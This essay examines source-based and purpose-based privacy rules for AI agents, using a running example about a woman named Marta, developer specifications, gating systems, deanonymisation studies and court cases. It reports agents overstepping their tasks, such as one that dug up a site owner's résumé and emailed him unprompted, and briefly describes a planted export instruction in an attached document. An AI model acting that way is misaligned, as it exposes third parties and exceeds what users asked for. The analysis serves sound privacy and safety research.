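Data minimisation fails badly in Marta's case. AirGapAgent, a 2024 system by Bagdasaryan and colleagues and one of the nine projects, treats information as private if the task doesn't need it. The list of Marta's mornings needs her address and her running route, so an agent that only minimised data would hand over both. Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed the system to stop a user's own data from leaking to other companies, not to protect third parties from the user. But the example shows that information can be relevant to a task and still be inappropriate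 to share.

Researchers have some defence. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu don't regard the nine projects as worthless, and mainly ask that people who test for compliance or minimisation say so. Nissenbaum accepts simplifications where the setting is fixed, since hospital software, for instance, can usually assume that the subject is a patient. Some substitute for norms also seems unavoidable in practice. The 2016 Datalog system, which Shvartzshnaider and Nissenbaum co-authored, started from crowdsourced expectations, though Shvartzshnaider and Duddu now regard surveys as a starting point that needs further investigation. The neglect of the evaluation isn't new either. Diamantis cites a 2017 review, co-written by Nissenbaum, in which none of the computer science papers examined had based its technical work on that part of the theory.

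Shvartzshnaider and Duddu instead recommend that researchers, officials and industry deliberate about what the norms are and whether new flows deserve acceptance. A model can't arrange that in the middle of a task, so people would have to deliberate in advance and leave the model to match each request to their conclusions. *Privacy Conductor* goes further and keeps the decision away from the model. An accountable person or body writes the policy, and separate software enforces it. A role counts only in the setting that grants it, so a doctor doing administrative work can't use a doctor's access to medical records.

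This arrangement suits a clinic, which has a manager, a staff list and a limited set of records. Marta's running club has no policy on who may use its posts, and neither do most of the pages an agent reads, so the model has to infer the norm. A developer can settle some recurring cases beforehand, and an obvious first one would be a schedule of a private person's movements.

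## The case for using both rules in order

A model that has to infer norms from the pages it reads will sometimes get them wrong. Supporters of a third position therefore limit what the model can access before it judges anything. They first use an item's source to determine whether the agent may access it at all, then use the purpose of the task to determine whether the agent may use it this time.

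Written as a procedure, the position has two gates.

1. The source gate comes before the agent opens an item. The agent, or the software around it, checks that the item is open to anyone or falls within the access the user has lawfully passed on, and that no label on it excludes the user. If the item fails, the agent leaves it alone, whatever the task.
2. The purpose gate applies to everything that passed. The agent checks whether the task needs the item and whether the use fits the setting the item came from. It checks the finished result in the same way, because a combination can be improper when its parts are not. If it can't tell what the task is for, and a mistake could hurt someone, it asks.

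Write *S* for the items that pass the source gate and *N*(*t*) for the items that task *t* justifies. The agent may use only

*S* ∩ *N*(*t*)

Describing the task differently changes *N*(*t*), but the agent never gets anything outside *S*.

### Why the order matters

The order of the two rules matters in practice because of who controls each check and what the model has already read by the time it decides. The order makes no mathematical difference, since *S* ∩ *N*(*t*) and *N*(*t*) ∩ *S* are the same set.

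The user normally supplies the purpose and can easily state a good one. The limits at the source gate mostly protect other people, such as a friend who wrote in confidence or a hospital that set a password. If a good enough purpose could open the source gate, anyone could get past those limits by claiming one. But an open source gate shows only that the user may read the item, so the agent can still refuse to help use it for a bad purpose.

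An agent should also limit its search for personal data when the user gives no purpose, at least until the user explains. An agent told to "find everything you can about Marta" could reasonably stop at her job and work email address and ask why the user wants more.

Running the source gate first also keeps forbidden material away from the model. *Privacy Conductor* gives an example from document search, where ranking confidential records by relevance before checking permissions can reveal information through the ranking alone. The paper's design therefore checks permissions using only labels and document identifiers before fetching any text.

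The drawback of a strict order is that it can block access to a record even when a good purpose ought to justify it, as when a doctor needs an unconscious patient's history. The procedure can allow access in such cases only if whoever controls the record wrote an exception into the source rule beforehand. A hospital can do that for emergencies, and a vehicle registry can do it for safety recalls, but nobody will foresee every case.

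People who defend the source rule on free-speech grounds gain little from using both rules in order. Public information always passes the source rule, so the result is the same as under the purpose rule alone. The source rule changes the result only for information that someone has restricted access to.

### Marta's tasks at the two gates

| Task | Source gate | Purpose gate | What the agent does |
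|---|---|---|---|
| Invite her to speak | Work email address and surgery message pass | The address fits; the message may help with dates, but only Marta may hear of it | Writes to her and proposes a date after her recovery |
| Check that she owns the house | Register entry passes | The owner's name fits | Confirms the name and leaves out the rest |
| List where she will be each morning | Home address and running route pass | The combination fits neither setting | Declines to make the list |

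None of the three tasks really tests the source gate, because the user can lawfully access all the data they involve. Suppose the agent, while choosing a date for the talk, could guess the password to Marta's hospital account and look up her next appointment. The purpose is kind, and Marta might benefit, but the source gate still rules out the lookup, and the agent doesn't have to weigh how kind the purpose is.

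### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Large developers already mix the two approaches in their published rules, though not always in this order. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. Its October 2025 version tells the model to withhold private information "even if the information is available somewhere online", and adds that whether information is private depends partly on context. Under these rules, data that passes a test of source must still pass a test of purpose. But the same document lets the model transform sensitive text, for instance by translating or summarising it, because the user supplied it.

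The exception for supplied text is a source rule. It makes sense for translation, because a user who pastes in a letter has already read it and the translation reveals little that is new. It works badly for aggregation. A user could paste in Marta's address and her club's posts and ask the model to arrange them by day and time. If nothing in the request showed his motive, the exception would seem to allow it, although the model should refuse to look up the same address for him. If the model applied both rules in order, supplying the text would satisfy only the source rule, and the request would still have to pass the purpose rule.

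OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, with a section called "Consider context carefully" that covers information the model has from earlier conversations, memory, files and tools. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the section's central rule, that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". Under the 2025 wording, the fact that information was public did not by itself justify using it; under the new rule, neither does having access to it, which matters more for an agent that can read a mailbox.

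The section also requires contextual integrity. In its example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant. The model can mention this in a private reply to her but must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues. In unclear or sensitive cases, the model should state its assumption or ask. For instance, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the payee's bank details have changed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added a default about following relevant social norms.

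Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, but he noticed a change in the root rules, which no developer or user can override. The 2025 version described these rules as mainly preventing catastrophes, physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority. The new one puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information". This gives privacy the one-way structure of the two gates, since a user's reasons can't override a root rule. A rule about controlling the side effects of an agent's actions moved from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly switch it off. Mowshowitz regrets that change, and it could matter for privacy, since an agent can disclose things in passing that nobody asked for.

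Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. The pregnancy example seems open to that criticism. It would be harder if the user asked the model to explain to her manager why she couldn't fly in the spring. The true explanation would reveal the private fact, which she may or may not want to share.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally prefers judgment to fixed rules, though it acknowledges that rules are easier to predict and harder to manipulate. The company's framework for agents warns against carrying information from one setting into another, as an agent would if it read about Marta's surgery while planning her talk and then mentioned it in a report on the event's budget. The framework also describes controls that let users give a tool one-time or permanent access. So Anthropic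 leaves the purpose gate mostly to the model's judgment and builds much of the source gate into the product.

The two companies may be converging. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. But Mowshowitz thinks the Spec still consists of principles and rules of action while the constitution emphasises character, and that this contrast has, if anything, widened.

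Both documents describe how models are meant to behave, and OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Its products therefore add controls that don't rely on the model's judgment. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work in the apps a user chooses to connect, under rules the user sets, with a separate check before they act.

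### Permissions that shrink to fit the request

Organisations often give an agent broad permissions so it can do many jobs. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, use a short-lived certificate to narrow those permissions for each request. Their system works in four steps.

1. A gateway outside the model reads the user's authenticated message and derives a certificate from it. The certificate lists the kinds of action the request calls for, the records it concerns and the effects it allows.
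2. The gateway hides every tool that the certificate doesn't cover.
3. When the model proposes an action, the gateway checks it against both the certificate and the organisation's standing permissions.
4. The gateway rejects a mismatch or asks for clarification. It can send a risky action that does match to a person for review.

The central rule is

*P*<sub>session</sub>(*u*) ⪯ *P*<sub>static</sub>(*a*)

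Here *u* is the user's request, *a* is the application the agent works through, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The permissions for this session can be narrower than the standing ones but never wider.

Suppose an agent is allowed to read and export records, and a user asks it to show this period's records and summarise anything odd. The certificate covers only reading and summarising, so the agent can't use the export tool. The tool stays unavailable even if an attached document contains an instruction to export everything, because only the user's own message can affect the certificate. If the user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete one, the gateway issues two certificates, the second only after the user has picked the record and confirmed the deletion.

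Zhu and Wang separate two guarantees. If the gateway works and sees every action, the agent can't exceed its standing permissions, however badly the gateway misreads the request. Keeping the agent within the request also requires an accurate certificate. In tests with correct reference certificates, a combined measure of whether a model could see or reach forbidden tools fell from 1 to 0. In 306 trials in which language models ran the whole process, no unsafe action went through, but the system still accepted unsafe authority at rates between 9% and 27%. In every such case it had only drafted the action. Zhu and Wang count these drafts as failures because a stream of plausible drafts could wear out reviewers. A further correction step removed the drafts but substantially reduced the useful work the system did.

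The certificate limits the agent to actions that fit the request, but it doesn't test whether the request is acceptable. Zhu and Wang define intent as what the user asked for, since nobody can observe the user's state of mind. The request "List where Marta will be each morning" would therefore yield an accurate certificate for reading her club's posts and the register. The system enforces data minimisation well, but the other half of the purpose gate, whether the use fits the setting, needs a separate check.

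### A gate in front of the document store

*Privacy Conductor* builds the source gate for an organisation such as a clinic, where people retrieve documents through an AI assistant. Each document has a label that gives its sensitivity and the roles that may receive it. When someone asks for a document, a program checks their role and the setting in which they hold it. For a sensitive document, the person must also be assigned to the individual it concerns, so a doctor can open only her own patients' records. The program refuses by default and never reads the wording of the request, so rewording it cannot widen anyone's access.

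The researchers created 105 documents and 24 people for an imaginary clinic and tested all 2,520 person-document pairs. The policy permitted 259 of the pairs, and the program matched the policy on every pair, as a program that follows written rules should. The more informative tests examined whether a language model could write the labels.

The researchers tried seven configurations of six models. The models chose the right level of sensitivity for 78% to 86% of the documents, but in the worst configuration they reproduced the list of permitted roles for only 23%. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, so some of the lists marked wrong may have been defensible. In a test that didn't depend on those answers, they had a model label the same documents five times with an identical request, and between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, depending on the configuration. Larger models,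 longer reasoning and majority votes didn't solve the problem.

The researchers also used 214 information flows from court cases about HIPAA. The most accurate configuration judged 87.8% correctly but allowed 11 of the 20 unlawful disclosures. If the other 194 flows were lawful, a program that allowed everything would have scored about 91%, so high accuracy is weak evidence here.

The design accounts for purpose only through roles and assignments. A nurse assigned to a patient can open the record to prepare a treatment or out of curiosity, and the program treats both requests alike. The researchers assume that everyone acts in good faith and aim to prevent accidents. For that aim, the evidence is strong and supports having people write the source gate's rules and software enforce them.

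### Checking the plan before acting

*PrivacyFlow* works at the purpose gate. Before the agent acts, the model goes through five stages.

1. It rates the sensitivity of the information involved and looks for material that would cross from one setting to another, such as a family matter that might end up in a public post.
2. It plans the task and records, for each piece of information, who created it, in what setting and for what purpose.
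3. It simulates what each recipient could infer from the new information together with what they already know.
4. It compares each flow, including those inferences, with the norms of the original setting.
5. It decides whether to carry out the plan, block it or consult the user. It can also revise the plan by leaving a detail out, making it vaguer or masking it.

The third stage catches leaks that a search for forbidden words would miss. In a pilot study, a meeting agenda never mentioned a confidential audit, but its references to "procedure deviations" and "remediation actions" were enough to reveal the audit to the manager under review.

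The researchers tested the design on PrivacyBench, which has 5,873 tasks in 986 simulated sequences involving email, calendars, notes and social media. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it, which the agent must infer from the situation. The agent can complete every task without leaking anything. The tests used six models, none of which is now its developer's newest. Utility measures how well the agent did the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

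| Model | Sequences without a leak, before | With PrivacyFlow | Utility, before | With PrivacyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 0.846 | 0.759 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 0.970 | 0.942 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 0.964 | 0.909 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 0.922 | 0.766 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 0.892 | 0.780 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 0.902 | 0.716 |

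Across the six models, PrivacyFlow cut the number of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80%. The researchers also tried simply telling three models to preserve privacy. This changed the share of tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash the share fell. PrivacyFlow's gain therefore seems to come from making the model work through the steps.

These figures have limitations. Gemini models both generated the simulated world and judged the results, although the researchers checked outputs by hand. PrivacyBench also counts only what the agent sends out or changes, so it wouldn't record a leak if an agent showed the user the list of Marta's mornings on his own screen.

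PrivacyFlow's main weakness is that no software enforces its decisions. The model that carries out the plan receives a list of approved information as guidance and can depart from it. *Privacy Conductor* enforces its rules exactly but does not take the task into account, so the two would complement each other. A clinic could put the enforced gate in front of its records and have the assistant reason about each use of the data the gate releases. A monitor like those in CaMeL or FIDES could then keep the assistant to its approved plan.

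### Do two gates refuse too much?

An agent that applies both rules refuses any use that either rule would block alone, so adding a second rule can never reduce refusals if the first stays the same. Mistaken refusals also accumulate. If the source rule wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable uses and the purpose rule wrongly blocks 10% of the rest, the agent refuses 14.5% of acceptable uses (1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145).

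The best reply is that the source gate can be less strict when a purpose gate follows it. With only a source gate, a developer who wanted to prevent the list of Marta's mornings would have to close the register or the club's posts to the agent. That would also block the house check or a friend's question about Saturday's run. With a purpose gate as well, the developer can block the list and leave both sources open.

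The purpose gate can also lead an agent to do part of a task instead of refusing it. The PrivacyFlow paper compares the same 5,873 tasks with and without its system, using Gemini 3.8 Flash. The system stopped 382 leaks and caused 57 new ones. It also fixed 73 task failures and caused 240 new ones. Of those 240, 201 came in tasks where neither version had leaked anything, so they prevented no leaks. The agent took no action in only 23 of the 201, mostly because it refused. In the other 178 it did part of the job, often leaving out a detail the recipient needed. That is better than refusing, but the omission can still matter, as when an email to a house-sitter leaves out the door code.

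An agent can also ask the user instead of refusing, and models differ widely in how often they do. Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user in 3.1% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25.3% and GPT-5.4 in 89.4%. When the researchers counted approved consultations as satisfying privacy, the share of sequences in which GPT-5.4 leaked nothing and did at least reasonably well rose from 69.9% to 98.2%. However, their simulated user accepted most plans with little pushback, and an agent that asks nine times out of ten leaves the user to apply the purpose gate in most tasks. Like GAAP's prompts, asking the user protects the user's own secrets but does not protect Marta.

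### Who answers for a mistake?

Using both rules makes it harder to tell whose rule failed than using one, because each side can blame the other. Suppose an assistant at a clinic emails a patient's diagnosis to the wrong department. The administrator who set the permissions can say the model should have noticed the email was improper, and the model's developer can say the administrator gave the assistant the record. Worse, each may take less care beforehand because the other rule exists.

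Good records solve part of this problem. *Privacy Conductor* reports the rule behind each decision, so the clinic can find and correct the rule or label that caused a wrong one. Zhu and Wang's certificates record how the gateway interpreted the user's request. Even PrivacyFlow, which relies entirely on model judgment, allows a rough diagnosis. Its researchers traced 63% of the 200 failures they examined to the planning stage and 27% to the initial sensitivity rating.

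But finding where a mistake began doesn't settle who is responsible for it, particularly when both gates were too loose. A workable rule would be to judge each gate as if the other didn't exist. The administrator would be responsible for giving the assistant records that its work never required, and the developer for a model that sends a diagnosis to people with no reason to have it. Each would be responsible even if the other could have prevented the disclosure. Under this rule, both might be at fault in the clinic's case.

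## Does public availability settle the matter?

Public information always passes a test of source, so an agent needs to consider purpose as well only if using public information can wrong someone. Defenders of the simplest source rule think it can't, because anyone could already have read the information. Critics give two replies, which people often confuse. One is that combining public facts can reveal something that none of them reveals alone. The other is that a fact is almost as well protected as a secret when nobody has time to look for it.

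### Aggregation and effort

The argument from aggregation is partly arithmetic. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of people in the United States, as Lermen, Paleka and colleagues recall in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). A rough calculation shows why. A ZIP code has something like 10,000 residents, about 5,000 of each sex, and living people have around 29,000 different birth dates between them (80 years of 365 days). The expected number of other people who share all three facts with a given resident is therefore about

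5,000 ÷ 29,000 ≈ 0.17

so most residents are the only ones with their combination. None of the three facts identifies anyone alone. It is therefore false that using public facts never reveals anything new, and the label formula, under which public facts stay public, misses this entirely.

Revealing something new doesn't always wrong anyone, though. If someone worked out from three public posts which football team Marta supports, she would have little to complain about. The argument also needs the premise that the result exposes her to harm, or that she had good reason to rely on people not knowing it. The list of her mornings meets both conditions. So the argument supports limits on some combinations of public facts, but not on all of them.

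The argument from effort is that people assemble a profile of someone only when it is worth the time and money to them. A man who is mildly curious about a former classmate won't pay an investigator $500 for a profile, but he might spend $3 and ten minutes on one.

The effort needed to find public information can protect people even when nobody combines it with other data. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) shows ChatGPT's deep research tool finding the name of someone's cat in an obscure part of a web page. The name was public and sounds harmless, but it had been safe only because it was hard to find, since websites use such details to check the identity of people who have forgotten their passwords.

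Defenders of the source rule can reasonably argue that cheap search makes access more equal, because people who could afford an investigator could always find obscure public information. A tenant can now check a landlord as thoroughly as the landlord checks the tenant. That benefit is real, but most of it comes from looking up particular facts, such as court judgments, which doesn't require profiling the landlord's whole life.

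### Practical obscurity

The US Supreme Court accepted a version of both arguments in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS journalist and the Reporters Committee had asked the FBI for the "rap sheet", or criminal history, of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Most events on a rap sheet are on public record somewhere, but the Court let the FBI withhold Medico's. It saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent person might find by searching courthouses and police stations around the country and a computerised summary held in one place. The summary would destroy what the Court called the "practical obscurity" of the records.

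The case gives less support to a purpose rule than people sometimes assume. It concerned what the government must release under the Freedom of Information Act, and it didn't restrict what a journalist could do with records he had found independently. Three months later, the same Court protected the newspaper in *Florida Star*. The Court also said the requester's reasons were irrelevant, so a reporter investigating corruption and a nosy neighbour would get the same answer. The ruling is therefore closest to a ban on certain types of output, regardless of who asks for them.

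In *The Public Information Fallacy* (2019), the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog argues that "public" has no settled meaning in law or in ordinary life. It can mean that anyone could obtain the information, that the state has released it, or only that it isn't private. Companies and officials use the word to justify what they do with information without saying which meaning they intend. In his view, calling information public is already a judgment about what people may do with it, so the label can't be a neutral justification for that judgment.

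A legislature can answer part of this question by defining "publicly available", as California did, and an agent could then apply that definition consistently. But the definition is still a choice, and British Columbia chose a much narrower one that excludes most social media.

### What agents find, and at what cost

In their profiling tests, Chen and colleagues compared agents with human experts. Thirty computer scientists, who had each been first author on a paper at a recent conference, agreed to be profiled. People then checked every fact by hand.

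| Who searched | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |

The experts needed about 71 seconds per fact, while the faster agent needed less than 5, and agents can work unattended. The "already public" defence also doesn't cover the errors shown in the table. If 7% of 96 facts are wrong, each profile contains six or seven false claims about a real person. Those claims were never public, because the agent made them up or took them from information about someone else.

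In a second study, 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations checked their own profiles. The agent found an average of 68 facts about each volunteer, and they confirmed 92% as accurate. For one volunteer, it correctly worked out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, none of which appeared in any single source. Three quarters of the volunteers found information that someone had published without their consent, and all of them said the material was out of their control.

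Both studies are small, and academics leave more public information about themselves than most people do. Chen and colleagues accept that their figures may be close to an upper limit. But they used models that are now well out of date, so it is not safe to assume that a current agent would find less.

Lermen and colleagues studied people who don't post under their own names. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers and had an agent search the web for the person behind each account. It correctly identified 226 (67%), at a cost of $1 to $4 each. It named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer for the rest.

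These users had never tried to hide, and the researchers say their accounts are much easier to identify than most. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Out of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge those matches themselves. In a much harder test, matching accounts across film communities on Reddit, their system found only 2.8% of the true matches when they allowed it almost no errors, while older methods found none.

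Online anonymity has weakened a great deal but has not disappeared. Lermen and colleagues conclude that "practical obscurity" no longer protects pseudonymous users, and they attribute this mainly to lower cost, since a skilled investigator could have noticed the same clues. The claim that an agent only does what any person could do is roughly true of a single search, but people will now run many more searches. At $4 each, checking 10,000 accounts would cost $40,000, while an investigator who spent two hours on each would need about ten years of full-time work.

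Wrong matches matter as much as right ones. About one in ten of the names the agent gave for Hacker News accounts belonged to someone else. A person who has never used the forum could be blamed for a stranger's posts, and he couldn't have prevented it by posting less.

Researchers have paid little attention to the aggregation of public information. Mireshghallah and Li analysed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with models memorising their training data or with protecting users' chats from direct leaks. The remaining 8% covered aggregation, the inference of personal attributes, and leaks by agents.

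### Details nobody asked for

In those studies, someone had told the agent to find a person. *Agent Meltdowns* shows that agents sometimes dig up personal details when the user wanted something else. The researchers gave agents ordinary tasks, such as summarising a data file on someone's website, and made the file unavailable. In one run, the agent kept looking for the file until it came across the site owner's résumé, which led it to an email address and several personal pages. It then drafted and sent an unsolicited email asking for the data. (The email tool was a simulation, so nobody received it.)

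In about 900 runs with GPT-5 in which something went wrong, the graders found 20 cases of medium or high severity in which an agent showed the user scraped details about a third party that the task hadn't called for. One of the four agent systems accounted for 15 of these cases, and two had none. When the web page was missing, the system with 15 cases showed such details in 13 of 120 runs. The software around the model therefore seems to matter a lot, and a developer can probably fix much of the problem there.

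These cases are rare, but they pose a difficulty for a rule based only on whether information is public. Every page the agent opened was public, so the rule would have permitted each step. A rule based on purpose would have stopped the agent at the résumé, because summarising a data file doesn't require the owner's career history.

### What people object to

In *Privacy Interests in Public Records* (2017), Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum showed people short scenarios and asked whether each use of information was acceptable. The information was the kind that governments commonly hold in public records, such as property ownership, marital status, voter registration and criminal history. The scenarios varied in who wanted the information (such as a bank, an employer or a friend) and whether it came from the person concerned, a government record or a data broker.

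Ease of access didn't determine what respondents considered acceptable. They thought marital status was easy to find but still judged it wrong to look up in some circumstances. They also disapproved of every scenario in which the information came from a data broker, even though they knew the same facts were in public records. Respondents under 35 were more critical of brokers and online government records than older respondents were, which contradicts the common belief that young people don't care about privacy.

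These results are evidence against the idea that public availability settles the matter, but they don't show that source is irrelevant. People cared a great deal about the immediate source, and rejected the assumption that permission to use a fact is the same whoever supplies it. An agent that compiles facts from many records for a stranger is more like a data broker than a government clerk, so people might well react to it as they did to data brokers, though the survey didn't ask about agents.

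Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people about AI. Participants rated conclusions that an AI system had put together from several sources as more invasive than conclusions drawn from one text. When asked whether looking into public information about someone is an invasion of privacy, their answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". Sixty people can't represent the public, and about half of the participants in the research were scholars. Still, the pattern is plausible. Many people seem unsure whether looking up public information is wrong, but much surer that they dislike the resulting profile.

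The source rule often relies on the claim that people who leave information in the open don't expect it to stay there. Surveys can test this claim, and the evidence so far suggests that many people do expect their information to stay where they left it, although surveys can't prove that anyone has been wronged.

### The OkCupid release

In May 2016, Danish researchers led by Emil Kirkegaard published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. The files contained usernames, ages, locations and answers to the site's questions, many of them about sex, drugs and politics. The researchers anticipated ethical objections and replied that the data was already publicly available, so the release "merely presents it in a more useful form".

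The defence was probably wrong about some of the published profiles, which had never been open to everyone. OkCupid let users restrict their profiles to people who had logged in, and the privacy scholar Michael Zimmer noted in *Wired* that the researchers seemed to have collected the data through an account on the site. A careful source rule would have excluded the restricted profiles, because data behind a login page is not fully public.

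The two rules lead to different conclusions about the profiles that really were open. A source rule allows republishing them, but putting them in "a more useful form" meant that users were no longer hard to find. Before the release, someone who wanted to know whether a colleague was on the site, and what he had said about sex, had to find his profile among millions. Afterwards, one search of a file was enough, and deleting the profile no longer helped. OkCupid had the dataset taken down with a copyright complaint, but a takedown can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

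The case also shows a problem with a crude purpose rule. The stated purpose was research, which privacy law tends to favour, so a rule based only on that label would have allowed the release. But research didn't require the usernames, let alone giving the file to everyone. People had answered those questions in order to find a partner, so a rule that compared the new recipients with the old ones would have prohibited the release.

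### Clearview in Britain and Canada

Clearview AI is a harder case, because its customers have a purpose that many people support. The company copies photographs of faces from public websites and had about 30 billion by 2023. A customer, usually a police force or another government agency, uploads a picture of someone and receives matching photographs with links to the pages they came from.

The UK regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview argued that British data protection law didn't apply to an American company serving foreign governments, and a lower tribunal agreed that the regulator had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) reversed that decision. It held that "behavioural monitoring" can include automatically collecting, sorting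 and storing data so that someone else can later profile a person with it, even if no human is watching. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025.

The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview argued that it doesn't monitor anyone's behaviour and that an order to delete the data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The campaign group Privacy International replied that serving foreign police does not exempt the company (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). No judgment had been reported by early December. All these decisions concern jurisdiction, so no British court has yet ruled on whether copying public photographs for this purpose is lawful.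 The Upper Tribunal's reading of "monitoring" is still relevant to agents, because under it assembling the data is significant even before anyone misuses it.

Canadian courts have addressed the main question. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (February 2026), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld an order requiring Clearview to stop offering its service in the province and to make its best efforts to stop collecting images of residents' faces and delete those it had. The province's privacy act generally requires consent but exempts information from certain public sources, including newspapers, magazines, books, registers that the public has a right to consult, and directories that people may refuse to appear in.

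Clearview wanted the exemption to cover everything on the open web. The province's privacy commissioner had rejected this, partly because people can change or remove what they post on social media, and a broad exemption would take that control away. The court added that a social network's users write most of its content, unlike a newspaper's readers.

The act also limits any use to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The commissioner found that Clearview failed this test too. People had posted their pictures for social reasons unrelated to police searches, the searches could harm them, and the vast majority would never be involved in a crime. British Columbia therefore applies something like the two gates. But the judges were asking only whether the commissioner's conclusions were reasonable, so they might have accepted a different answer too.

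A 2025 ruling in Alberta separated the two tests. The judge held that the province's similar exemption was so narrow that it violated freedom of expression, since ordinary search engines would also break the law. The judge therefore widened the exemption, which the law firm BLG, in a bulletin cited in Mondaq's *Beyond BC Court of Appeal upholds broad reach of provincial privacy laws*, described as opening the door to data scraping. But the judge also accepted the finding that Clearview had no reasonable purpose, so the company lost even under the broader definition of "public".

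The dispute may not be over. Clearview applied to the Supreme Court of Canada in April for permission to appeal, and the court's docket, last updated in June, shows no decision (*Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia*, 2026).

### Would it be enough to punish misuse?

Defenders of open access can accept nearly all of this and still object to a second check based on purpose. In their view, the person who uses the information to stalk, defraud or harass someone is the wrongdoer, so the law should punish him and leave everyone else free to read it. The free-speech arguments for the source rule lead naturally to this position, which is attractive because it puts no burden on the many people who look others up for harmless reasons.

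Some evidence supports letting agents use public data freely. The tool that Chen and colleagues built can help the people it describes, and several volunteers used its reports to get pages about themselves removed. Restricting agents may also protect people less than expected. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse privacy-invading tasks, the four models they tested still cooperated almost every time, and the highest refusal rate was 7%, at one stage of the work. If that still holds for newer models, a refusal policy could inconvenience honest users without stopping a determined stalker from profiling someone. However, the researchers tested only a written instruction, not a model trained to refuse.

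The main difficulty with relying on punishment is detection. A penalty deters someone only if

*q* × *F* > *G*

where *q* is the chance of being caught, *F* the penalty and *G* what he expects to gain. Cheap profiling lets many more people act on a small *G*, and *q* is likely to be tiny, because the person profiled usually never learns that it happened. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies could reliably detect this kind of misuse either, since the requests can resemble ordinary work. A larger *F* could compensate in theory, but only for people who think about the risk.

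Punishment also tends to come late. More than four years after the British fine, the courts were still deciding whether the regulator had the power to impose it. In the United States, people whose photographs Clearview had used began suing in 2020. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that a federal appeals court has since thrown out the settlement, partly because of its "meager" benefits for people in the nationwide group. Clearview is at least a known company with an address and money, while a man who asks his own agent for Marta's schedule may leave no trace until he turns up where she is.

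And sometimes there is nobody to punish. The user whose agent looked up a stranger's résumé had asked it to summarize a data file. He didn't misuse any data, and it would be strange to fine him for what the agent did on its own initiative.

The reply is therefore much better for single lookups than for profiles. If an agent gives a buyer the name on a property register, harm is rare and the benefit is clear, so it is reasonable to leave the exceptions to the police. A compiled schedule of a private person's mornings has few honest uses. A rule that separates lookups from profiles will miss some cases, such as Rebecca Schaeffer's, in which a single address was enough for her killer to find her.

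## Which rule can a model learn?

Developers usually teach a model to tell a lookup from a profile by training it on examples labeled with the right answer. Software can produce these labels for a source rule at almost no cost, but a purpose rule requires people to judge each case, and they don't always agree.

### Labels for a source rule

When an agent opens a page or a file, the software around it can record the address and whether the page required a login. A developer can turn these records into millions of labelled examples without asking for anyone's opinion.

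How much the model has to learn depends on what the developer means by "source". If the rule permits whatever the user can lawfully reach, it allows nearly everything the agent can open, so the model has almost nothing to learn. If the rule permits only public pages, the model has to keep track of which facts came from them. If the rule uses provenance labels, the model has to combine the labels of several items, but software can already do this exactly.

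An agent could lose track of where facts came from during a long task. By the fortieth step, it may be working from its own summary of a dozen emails and web pages, and the summary may not show which fact came from which. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether models can still trace each fact to its source at that point. In AgentCIScope, a benchmark of leaks by agents (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), task length had only a weak effect on how often agents leaked. But an agent can leak a fact even when it can trace its source, so this is weak evidence about whether agents remember sources. Developers can avoid the problem by having software track the labels, as FIDES does, so that the model doesn't need to learn the rule.

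The labels are also limited by the records, which show that a page is open but not how the information got there. A model trained on these labels would therefore learn a cruder rule than the one in California's statute.

### How far people agree about purpose

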